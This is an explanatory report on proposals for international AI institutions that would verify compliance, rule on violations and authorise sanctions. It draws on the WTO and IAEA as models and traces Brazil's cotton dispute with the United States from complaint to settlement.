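# International AI institutions that verify compliance, rule on violations and authorise sanctions: the WTO and IAEA as models

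## Three functions: verifying, ruling and authorising sanctions

Since about 2023, researchers, AI companies and a growing number of governments have proposed an international institution to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some proposals would create little more than a research panel or a standards office, while others would have the institution help enforce an agreement between states. No such institution exists as of November 2026, and advocates usually cite the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models.

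Enforcement has three functions: verification, adjudication and the authorisation of sanctions. *Verification* is gathering and testing evidence on whether a state is keeping its obligations. *Adjudication* is deciding, on the evidence and the rules, whether a state has broken an obligation. A formal decision that it has is a *non-compliance finding*. An *authorised sanction* is a penalty that states may lawfully impose because an international body has approved it. States impose these penalties themselves, since neither the WTO nor the IAEA has a police force. In this report, an *AI body* is any proposed international institution that would perform at least one of these functions for AI.

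The three functions depend on one another. Suppose ten households share a well and agree, in a dry summer, to take no more than 500 litres a day each. Without meters, nobody knows who is taking too much, and the households suspect one another. They fit meters, and one shows 700 litres. The owner blames a burst pipe. If the households have no agreed way to settle whether a burst pipe excuses her, each neighbour decides alone. Two might cut off her supply while one takes her side, and she stops cooperating with any of them. Now suppose a committee hears her case and finds that no pipe had burst, but can do nothing about it. She goes on taking 700 litres, and her neighbours, who can all read the meter, start to wonder why they are still keeping to 500.

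The WTO, which began work in 1995, administers the agreements that limit the tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers of its more than 160 members. A member that believes another has broken an agreement can bring a complaint. A panel, normally of three trade specialists, hears both sides and reports on whether the measure breaks the rules. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts the report. If the losing member still does not comply, the same body can authorise *retaliation*, which allows the complainant to suspend trade benefits it owes to the loser. Brazil won this right against the United States in a dispute over cotton. The WTO has no inspectorate, so governments and their exporters detect violations, and the complainant brings the evidence. This works tolerably well for trade because tariffs are published in law and lost export orders show up in company accounts.

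The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called *safeguards*, consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons must accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspectors can catch a false declaration, as they did in North Korea in 1992. Their reports go to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-state executive, which decides whether a state has failed to comply. Because the Board consists of governments, its decisions are political as well as technical. The agency's own penalties are limited to withdrawing its assistance and suspending a state's membership privileges. For anything heavier, the Board must report the state to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, where any of the five permanent members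 can veto sanctions.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and collects the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it can also show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for institutions in particular. The difficulty of detecting AI affects whether inspectors could do their work, but it has much less to do with how a board votes or who may impose a penalty.

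### What an AI agreement might oblige states to do

*Training* is the computation that produces or improves an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers as it processes large amounts of data. One such computation is a *training run*. *Inference* is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *AI chips* are processors that carry out very many of these operations at once. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres.

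Many proposals start from chips because a large training run takes a lot of hardware and electricity, usually in one place, for weeks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States lets some Chinese buyers have under licence according to VOA, can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H200s would take about 29 days to reach the Act's threshold.

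The evidence needed to verify an AI agreement depends on what states have promised to do. They could promise to ban training runs above some number of FLOP, or only to report them. They could declare their AI chips and data centres, much as states declare nuclear material to the IAEA. They could also require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to let outsiders repeat the tests. Inspectors can count chips, but the purpose of a computation is much harder to determine from outside the data centre, and a test result depends on who ran the test and how hard they tried to find dangerous abilities.

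*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of what international institutions could do. It includes four functions under rulemaking and enforcement: setting standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance (through audits, evaluations and licences) and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. It does not list adjudication or sanctions separately, though a body that controlled chips could punish a state by withholding them. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but allowed that the great powers might share an interest in safety.

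They also cited estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of FLOP needed, but the rest comes from better methods, which reduce it. A limit set in FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year unless somebody had the authority to revise it.

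### When the threat of a sanction deters

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to carry out a secret training run above an agreed limit. It will suffer a penalty only if inspectors detect the run, adjudicators then find a breach, and other states then impose the sanction. If the government simply compares expected loss with gain, it will comply when

p(detect) × p(finding) × p(sanction) × loss > gain

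Here p(finding) is the probability of a non-compliance finding once inspectors have detected the run, and p(sanction) is the probability of a penalty once there is a finding. The loss is the harm the penalty does to the state.

If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, none would look bad by itself, but their product would be only 0.28. To deter cheating, the loss would then have to exceed 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times the gain. If cheating were worth $10 billion to the government, a penalty of $30 billion would not stop it. Perfect detection would lower the multiple only to about 2.9, while raising the chance of a sanction from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower it to about 2. If any of the probabilities were zero, no penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

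The condition leans on some strong assumptions:

- The government acts as a single calculator that is indifferent to risk, and what counts is its own belief about the probabilities, whatever the inspectors' real record.
- Breaking the agreement has no other cost, such as a damaged reputation or trouble with the country's own courts.
- Gain and loss arrive together. A penalty that comes five years later weighs less.
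- The state keeps its gain even when it suffers the sanction. If punishment also strips it of the gain, the multiple falls from 3.6 to about 2.6.
- The chance of a sanction does not depend on the size of the gain.

The last of these is the most doubtful for AI. A government that expects a secret training run to give it a large military or economic lead may also expect other states to be too frightened, or too dependent on its technology, to punish it afterwards.

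Adjudication can strengthen deterrence when compliant states also risk punishment, even though a factor of 0.7 shrinks the product. Let p be the product of the three probabilities and q the chance that a state is punished despite keeping the rules. Compliance then carries an expected loss too, so the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × loss > gain. Suppose unclear evidence makes an innocent state look guilty four times in ten. If other states punish on suspicion alone, half of the time, then p is 0.40 and q is 0.20, and the loss must exceed five times the gain. If adjudicators first confirm seven in ten real breaches and wrongly confirm one in ten false alarms, p is 0.28 and q is 0.02, and the multiple drops to about 3.8. Adjudication makes punishment slower and less certain, but it improves deterrence in this example because compliant states are punished much less often.

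### Whether states need deterring

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to do what the treaty requires, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Clearer rules, technical help and persistent questioning address these causes better than penalties, which do little about them. States also seldom use sanctions for treaty breaches, because sanctions hurt those who impose them too.

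An AI agreement would lend this view plenty of support. Developers often use one model to generate material on which they train the next, and two honest governments could disagree about whether the FLOP spent on generating that material counts towards a training limit. Capacity is also uneven. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports, citing the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, that high-income countries have around 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

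George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States may comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually raises the gain from cheating, on the right-hand side of the deterrence condition, so it needs a larger punishment to hold. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

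Whether an agreement needs enforcement depends largely on the obligation. A duty to report large training runs is fairly shallow where developers already publish some of the same information, and there the remedies Chayes and Chayes propose may be enough. A cap that stopped American and Chinese companies from training their next models would be very deep. Neither government could plausibly claim that it lacked the capacity to comply, and the reward for cheating might be enormous. For a cap, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument. They show that deep agreements need enforcement, but not that states will agree to supply it. Without enforcement, governments are likely to sign shallow texts, and in 2026 they mostly did.

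### Where governments stand in late 2026

The closest thing to a government proposal for an AI body came from Norway and Finland in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. A News reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers an IAEA-like body inside the UN. He would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely for its link to the UN, according to a Politico interview relayed in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub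 control uman”*. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

Two more appeals followed in November. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron secured the backing of governments and seven AI companies for a Paris Call. The developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and build in ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Exclusion from markets would be a real penalty, but he named no body to decide which companies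 should be excluded.

On the 23rd, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted by Arab News. He wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, among other things, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Mediafax notes that the organisers did not seek a treaty or binding rules. Guterres spoke of compatible national approaches instead of a single model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, which found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall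 during his successor's term.

The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In the preparatory talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mechanism for reporting national security incidents, and American export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that the next step was to define threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models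 before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

All of this depends on what each government chooses to tell the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what a notification would contain. A hotline can still prevent a misunderstanding, but a state that wanted to hide a training run could choose not to use it.

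China has also created an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

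| Initiative (2026) | Verification | Adjudication | Authorised sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | None among its reported aims | None | None |
| Norwegian-Finnish call (September) | Yes, through a new institution | None | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September) | None; each side reports on itself | None | None |
| Paris Call (November) | Partial: outside evaluation of companies' models | None | None; Macron has suggested a condition on market access |
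| Guterres's Bridgetown framework (November) | Partial: independent evaluation and oversight, in a form still open | None | None |

The empty columns reflect what the two leading AI powers have said about limits. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. He also called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements", so he does not deny the risks. He objects to an outside authority, and that objection would apply to a binding finding or an authorised sanction whatever the evidence behind it.

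China's position is less direct. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed Global Times went further, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Guo was responding to executives, several of whom also want America to keep its lead, not to a treaty that would bind both countries equally. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* nonetheless reads Beijing as unwilling for now to accept outside limits on development.

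A day later, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo restated China's support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance and for a framework based on broad consensus. This position leaves more room for an international institution than Trump's speech does. Much would depend on what consensus meant in practice, because the accused state could block a finding if it needed every member's consent.

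## Brazil's cotton case against the United States: a WTO dispute from complaint to sanction

Until 1995, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that preceded the WTO, settled disputes by consensus. Because the consensus had to include the accused state, that state could block the creation of a panel, the adoption of the panel's report, and any retaliation. Losing states often let reports through, but they did not have to. According to Grossman and Sykes (2011), in *‘Optimal’ Retaliation in the WTO*, GATT members authorised retaliation once in nearly fifty years, in the 1950s, and the complainant never used it.

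The governments that founded the WTO reversed this rule. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the Dispute Settlement Body creates a panel, adopts a report or authorises retaliation unless its members decide by consensus not to. A consensus exists when no member at the meeting formally objects. Under this "reverse consensus", the winning state can secure the decision alone by objecting to its rejection, and the loser can stop a ruling only if the winner agrees. In return, members promised not to decide for themselves that another member had broken the rules, and not to retaliate without authorisation. They kept ordinary consensus for some other decisions, including the appointment of appeal judges, which later allowed the United States to disable the appeals stage by blocking appointments.

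Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies, *US–Upland Cotton* (case DS267), went through every stage of the new procedure.

### What Brazil objected to

The United States was the world's largest cotton exporter, with about 37 per cent of world trade after 2000. In the 2002 fiscal year its government spent $5.1 billion supporting a crop worth $2.9 billion at harvest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*. Much of the support came through marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments, which rise when the price falls. Suppose the government guarantees farmers 52 cents a pound (the loan rate in the 2008 farm law) and the market price drops to 40 cents. The government pays the 12-cent difference, so farmers have little reason to plant less. American cotton keeps reaching the world market, and the price stays low for growers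 elsewhere.

The WTO's subsidies agreement restricts two kinds of subsidy. It bans outright *prohibited subsidies*, which depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. An *actionable subsidy* breaks the rules only if it harms another member, for instance by significantly suppressing the world price.

Brazil alleged that the marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments suppressed the price of cotton, and that two other programmes were prohibited outright: "Step 2" payments to exporters and domestic users of American cotton, and export credit guarantees. Under the main guarantee programme, GSM-102, the US government promised to repay the lender if the foreign buyer of American farm goods defaulted. The guarantee typically covered 98 per cent of the principal, for a fee that the law then capped at 1 per cent of the guaranteed value. Such a guarantee is an export subsidy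 if the fees don't cover the programme's long-term costs.

### Complaint, panel and appeal

A complainant first requests *consultations*, which are confidential talks between the two governments. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it may ask for a panel. Brazil requested consultations on 27 September 2002 and a panel the following February, according to *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, the Office of the US Trade Representative's chronology of the case. The Dispute Settlement Body postponed the request once and created the panel at its March meeting. A respondent can gain only one such postponement because of reverse consensus.

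A respondent also cannot stall by rejecting panellists. If the parties cannot agree on three people within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. Brazil asked on 9 May 2003, and the Director-General appointed the panel ten days later.

The panel first had to decide whether much of Brazil's complaint was allowed. A "peace clause" in the WTO's agriculture agreement protected farm subsidies from challenge as long as support for a crop stayed at or below its 1992 level. For American cotton that level was about $2.0 billion, and support in the 1999 to 2002 marketing years averaged $3.28 billion. The US government argued that the "direct payments" in this total should not count because farmers received them whatever they grew. The panel disagreed, because farmers who took the money could not plant fruit, vegetables or wild rice on the land. With these payments included,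 support exceeded the 1992 level and the peace clause did not protect the subsidies. In September 2004 the panel found that the price-linked payments had significantly suppressed the world price of cotton, and that the Step 2 payments and export credit guarantees were prohibited subsidies.

The United States appealed. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear each appeal, and they can consider only questions of law. In March 2005 the three hearing this case upheld the main findings, though one of them thought that export credit guarantees lay outside the rules until governments negotiated specific limits for them. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the reports eighteen days later, which formally obliged the United States to change its programmes.

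### How a panel establishes facts without inspectors

The complainant has to bring the evidence and carries the burden of proof. It must make a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to succeed if the other side offers no answer. Brazil relied on figures for prices and payments and on an econometric model of the subsidies' effect on the market, and American officials filed detailed criticisms of the model. Later in the case Brazil also claimed that the payments had increased the American share of the world market, but it lost on that point because it had not made a prima facie case. Once a panel finds a breach, however, the breach is presumed to have hurt other members, and the respondent has to show otherwise.

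Panels can also look for evidence themselves. They may seek information from any person or body, after telling the government concerned. They may also consult experts or ask a group of experts for a written report on a scientific question. Governments "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's requests. The cotton panel sent the US government several rounds of questions and data requests in early 2004, and Brazil commented on the answers.

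A government can still refuse a panel's request for information. In *Canada–Aircraft*, a dispute over Canadian support for regional jets, a panel asked Canada for details of a state export agency's financing for an American airline. Canada declined, citing commercial confidentiality, and the panel drew no conclusion from the refusal. On appeal in 1999, the Appellate Body held that members have a duty to answer such requests, and that a panel may draw an *adverse inference* from a refusal, which means concluding that the missing information would have hurt the state that withheld it. The Appellate Body added that it might well have done so itself, but it let the panel's decision stand because the choice was within the panel's discretion.

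The subsidies agreement goes further by providing a special procedure for collecting evidence at the start of a case, under which panels *should* draw adverse inferences from a refusal to cooperate. Brazil invoked this procedure, but on the day the Dispute Settlement Body created the cotton panel, the body's chairman was still consulting the two governments about appointing someone to run it.

Adverse inference can substitute for inspection only when the complainant already knows roughly what is missing. Brazil knew that an airline had bought Canadian jets and that somebody had financed them. If a government hid a large training run in an undeclared data centre, a rival might not know which records to ask for, and a panel could hardly hold the absence of records against a state when nothing else pointed to a breach. An AI body could use adverse inference to penalise states that refuse to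 explain suspicious evidence, but it would need another way to find that evidence.

### Seven years to a sanction

A losing state that cannot comply at once gets a "reasonable period" to do so, usually 15 months at most. The United States had until 1 July 2005 to withdraw the prohibited subsidies and until 21 September to deal with the price-linked payments. It closed one of the smaller credit programmes, announced the end of another, and changed the fees for GSM-102, which raised some hopes. Congress repealed Step 2 with effect from August 2006, thirteen months after the deadline. The marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments carried on much as before.

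Two articles of the Understanding then conflicted over timing. If the parties disagree about whether the loser has complied, a *compliance panel* decides, where possible with the original panellists. But reverse consensus protects a request to retaliate only within 30 days of the compliance deadline, and no compliance panel could finish by then. So in July and October 2005, Brazil asked for authority to retaliate. The US government objected to the amounts, which sent the matter to arbitration, and the two sides agreed to suspend it while they argued about compliance.

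The compliance panel found in December 2007 that the price-linked payments still suppressed world prices and that GSM-102 was still an export subsidy. A compliance panel may examine an entire revised programme, as Davey and Sapir note in *United States*, so a government can't protect the rest of a measure from review by altering one part. On appeal, the judges found the panel's reasoning about American data on the programme's costs inconsistent and reversed one intermediate finding. They upheld the conclusion because GSM-102's design did not allow it to cover its long-term costs.

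| Stage | Time limit | Time in the cotton case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations before a panel request | 60 days | 132 days |
| Panel, from creation to published report | 9 months | Almost 18 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | 136 days |
| Adoption after the appeal report | 30 days | 18 days |
| Time to comply | Usually no more than 15 months | 102 days for prohibited subsidies; 184 days for price-linked payments |
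| Compliance panel | 90 days | 446 days |
| Appeal on compliance | 60 days, or 90 at most | 111 days |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days after the compliance deadline | 371 days after it resumed, and about four years after the deadlines |
| Authorisation after the award | On request, with no fixed limit | 80 days |

The time limits add up to a little over three years, counting the full 15 months to comply and an appeal at both stages. Brazil waited seven years and almost two months, from September 2002 to November 2009, for authority to retaliate. Some of the delay was Brazil's own choice, since it let eleven months pass after the second deadline before requesting a compliance panel, perhaps in the hope that Congress would act. Adjudicators were responsible for much of the rest. A panel that misses its deadline need only write to the Dispute Settlement Body with its reasons and a new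 estimate. In this case the reasons included the complexity of the dispute and, on appeal, the translators' workload.

A late ruling against an annual subsidy still has some value because it can stop the next payment, but it would have much less value against a three-month training run.

### How the arbitrators set the amount

Retaliation in the WTO must normally be "equivalent" to the harm the violation does to the complainant. The subsidies agreement is looser. It allows "appropriate" countermeasures against prohibited subsidies, and countermeasures "commensurate" with the adverse effects of actionable ones. Brazil used this latitude to claim $2.681 billion. According to McGivern (2009), a trade lawyer at White & Case, the arbitrators awarded $294.7 million on 31 August 2009, using the figures for their base year. This was about 11 per cent of Brazil's claim.

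For the price-linked payments they used a model of the world cotton market to estimate what would have happened in 2005 without them. The price would have been 9.38 per cent higher, and growers outside the United States would have produced more. If P and Q are the price and quantity with the subsidies, and P′ and Q′ those without, then

harm = (P′ − P) × Q + P′ × (Q′ − Q)

The first term is what growers lost on the cotton they sold. The second is the value of the extra cotton they would have grown at the higher price. Suppose growers sold 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne, and without the subsidies would have sold 103 tonnes at $1,094. They lost $9,400 on the 100 tonnes and $3,282 on the other three. Grossman and Sykes object that part of the $3,282 is not a loss, because the growers used the land and labour for something else.

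The harm to all countries outside the United States came to $2.905 billion. Brazil grew about 5.1 per cent of those countries' cotton, and the arbitrators gave it a matching share of the total, $147.3 million a year. The figure was fixed regardless of later prices.

The result depended on how quickly growers elsewhere would respond to a change in price. If they respond strongly, as they can over many years, a cut in American output moves the price less and the harm is smaller. The US government wanted to use long-run estimates of this response, and Brazil wanted short-run ones. The arbitrators accepted Brazil's because it had made a plausible case and the burden of proof at this stage lay with the United States. Uncertainty about the facts therefore helped Brazil here, although it had counted against Brazil in the market-share claim.

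Export credits got a formula instead of a fixed sum. The arbitrators added the value of the cheap credit to the value of the extra exports it had made possible, and then counted only the effect on Brazil. On the 2006 figures this gave $147.4 million, close to the other award by coincidence. The National Cotton Council's *Summary of Arbitration Decision in Brazil WTO Case*, by the American industry's own association, reduced the calculation to

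next year's retaliation = 1.034 × guarantees to Brazilian recipients + 0.099 × guarantees to all others

An extra $100 million of guarantees to buyers in Brazil would thus allow about $103 million more retaliation, while the same amount to buyers elsewhere would allow about $10 million more. The penalty rises and falls with the violation, so the violator has a reason to cut back even if it won't stop. The United States had no such incentive to reduce the price-linked payments.

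Brazil argued that retaliation should be large enough to make the United States comply. The arbitrators said they had no power to increase the amount for that purpose. They also refused to let Brazil retaliate for harm to other countries. Grossman and Sykes find this sensible, because otherwise ten injured countries could each punish the same violation in full. But only Brazil had brought a claim, so about 95 per cent of the estimated harm from the price-linked payments carried no penalty.

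American support for cotton in the 2009 fiscal year was about $3.1 billion, more than twenty times the fixed award. Deterring a violation depends on what the violator gains from it, but WTO arbitrators measure the harm to the complainant, which may bear no relation to that gain.

Economists disagree about whether this is a fault. Grossman and Sykes describe two views. One is that retaliation exists to bring about compliance, so it should at least wipe out the gain from the violation. The other is that a government should be free to break a rule when it gains more than everyone else loses, so retaliation need only match those losses. The cotton award is hard to defend on either view. It was too low to wipe out the gain, and retaliation that covers a twentieth of the harm will encourage violations in which other countries lose more than the violator gains.

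### The threat against patents and copyrights

Countries usually retaliate with punitive tariffs, which also raise prices for their own buyers. Brazil imported $18.7 billion of American goods, but most were machinery, components and other inputs for its own industry. It therefore asked to suspend obligations on services and intellectual property as well as on goods. Retaliating in a different area of trade from the violation is called *cross-retaliation*. Brazil could, for example, let its companies make an American medicine without the patent holder's permission, which would cost the patent holder money but might lower prices for Brazilian patients.

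Under the Understanding, a complainant should first seek to retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred, and all goods count as one sector. It may retaliate under another agreement, or "cross-retaliate", only if retaliation in goods is not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. The arbitrators accepted that tariffs on industrial inputs would hurt Brazil too much. They also let Brazil spare certain consumer goods, such as food and medicine, where American suppliers had more than 20 per cent of its imports. That still left $409.7 million of goods to tax, more than the $294.7 million award. Brazil could therefore cross-retaliate only in years when its total entitlement exceeded the value of the goods it could tax, and only for the excess. This threshold would change with the volume of trade. McGivern complained that the arbitrators had not explained the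 20 per cent figure. He also warned that the US government could keep its guarantees just low enough for Brazil's entitlement to stay under the threshold.

Applied to 2008 data, the formula allowed Brazil a total of $829.3 million in retaliation, of which $268.3 million could be used for cross-retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brazil announced tariffs on about $591 million of trade in goods from 7 April 2010 and began the process of suspending intellectual property rights for the remaining $238 million.

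American drug makers and film studios gained nothing from cotton subsidies but now stood to lose because of them. That gave Washington a stronger reason to settle than a tariff on, say, American cosmetics would have. On 1 April, six days before the tariffs were due to take effect, the two governments reached an understanding.

### Whether the United States complied

The United States kept its payments to American cotton farmers. To compensate for the damage, it agreed to pay $147.3 million a year, equal to the fixed part of the award, into a fund for cotton growers in Brazil and certain other countries. It also raised the fees for GSM-102 and agreed to regular talks, on the understanding that the cotton programmes would not change before the next farm law. Some members of Congress tried to ban the payments to Brazil and failed.

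That farm law, passed in February 2014, replaced older support for cotton growers with a form of revenue insurance, the Stacked Income Protection Plan. Brazil was still dissatisfied and seemed ready to ask for another compliance panel, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). It settled in October instead. The United States paid a final $300 million and limited GSM-102 guarantees to 18 months, with fees that reflected the risk. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to bring a new case against American cotton support until the end of September 2018. On 16 October, twelve years after the request for consultations, the two governments notified the WTO that the dispute was over.

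When the parties to a dispute cannot settle, the first aim under the Understanding is usually the withdrawal of the illegal measure, with compensation as a temporary substitute. By that standard, the United States arguably complied in part and paid Brazil to drop the rest. It withdrew the Step 2 payments late, reformed GSM-102 in steps over nine years, and replaced some of the price-linked support with insurance in 2014. No panel ever examined the new insurance, because Brazil had agreed not to ask for one. Crawford, a member of the House agriculture committee, argued in *U.S., Brazil Cotton Agreement Protects Trade* that the insurance weakened Brazil's claim and left it few options. He may have been right, but he was defending a programme he had helped to write.

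The sanction mattered even though Brazil never imposed it. The price-linked payments continued after the ruling of 2005 and the compliance ruling of 2008, and Congress re-enacted essentially the same programmes in the 2008 farm law. The US government offered money and new terms for its credit programme only when retaliation was days away. The settlement gained Brazil a lot but did less for growers in Benin and Chad, who sold at the same depressed world price. Their governments had joined the case as third parties, which gave them a right to be heard but no share in the award.

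### How often members obey rulings

Most WTO disputes end sooner and with less trouble than the cotton case. Bruce Wilson, a former director of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the first decade of rulings in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007). He found that the losing government had said it would comply in virtually all cases, and had already done so in most. Members have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995, and the Dispute Settlement Body has authorised retaliation in fewer than twenty. Several of the members authorised to retaliate, including Brazil in the cotton case, never did.

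These figures are encouraging but need careful reading. Governments bring complaints that they expect to win and that are worth the legal fees, so many small breaches are never counted. A settlement can also be mistaken for compliance, and anyone compiling the figures has to decide whether the cotton case counts as a success, and from what date. The average ruling also requires only a fairly modest change, such as recalculating an anti-dumping duty. The disputes that reached retaliation were disproportionately about support for farmers and aircraft makers, or about public health, where complying does a government serious political harm at home. This is what one would expect from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about deep agreements. Disputes over a cap on AI training would resemble these cases more than the average one.

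### No damages for the past, little leverage for the small

Brazil asked for a one-time $350 million to cover the Step 2 payments that the United States had made between the July 2005 deadline and their repeal a year later. The arbitrators refused because retaliation is allowed only until the illegal measure is withdrawn, and the United States had already withdrawn this one. A government can therefore break a rule, defend the measure for several years, withdraw it at the end and owe nothing. Grossman and Sykes report that trade lawyers call this the "three-year free pass".

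Defenders reply that governments would sign fewer and weaker commitments if they had to pay for past damage whenever they lost a case. Many breaches are also honest disagreements about unclear rules. One of three appeal judges thought that the American export credit guarantees were not yet subject to the export subsidy rules, and it would seem harsh to charge a government for years of conduct that a judge considered lawful. This is a good argument for not counting harm before a ruling, but it is much weaker for the year after July 2005, when the United States knew that the Step 2 payments were illegal and kept making them. An agreement could charge governments only for the later period.

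The other complaint is that the right to retaliate is less useful to small economies. Brazil could frighten American companies because it is a large market for them. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators ruled that it could suspend intellectual property obligations worth $21 million a year. The Dispute Settlement Body authorised the suspension in 2013. More than a decade later, Antigua had not used the right and the United States had not brought its law into line with the ruling.

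Defenders point out that small states were worse off under the GATT, when a large respondent could block a ruling. Now they can obtain one, and most losing governments comply without any retaliation. The promise not to punish alleged breaches unilaterally also protects small states more than large ones, since they are the easiest to bully. None of this helps when a powerful government ignores a ruling, as Antigua found. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a winner transfer its right to retaliate to another member, so that a small country could pass it to one with a bigger market. WTO members have never agreed to this.

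## The blocked WTO Appellate Body and the national security exception

On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked the Dispute Settlement Body for a panel on American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but a first objection only delays a panel until the next request. Brazil may well win the case, but it is unlikely to get a sanction like the one it used in the cotton dispute, because the United States can now block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

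### How one member emptied the court

Appellate Body judges serve four-year terms, renewable once. Reverse consensus does not cover their appointment, so a single member can veto a candidate, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA bloqueiam pedido do Brasil para instalar painel na OMC* explains.

The Obama administration used this veto in 2016 against a South Korean judge whose rulings it disliked, but it let members fill the seat with someone else. From 2017 the first Trump administration blocked every appointment, and the Biden administration continued to do so. As the judges' terms ran out, their number fell from seven in early 2017 to three by October 2018, the minimum needed to hear a case. Only one was left from 11 December 2019, as Africanews' *Africa joins rest of the world in opposing US position at WTO* (2019) had warned that June, and the last judge left in November 2020.

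The Understanding obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise, but no procedure enforces this duty. Colombia invoked it again on 24 November, when it presented for the 102nd time a proposal on behalf of 132 members to start choosing judges. The United States refused again. Some lawyers have suggested appointing judges by majority vote in the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. Members have never tried this, perhaps because they fear that the United States would leave.

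### The American complaints and the answers to them

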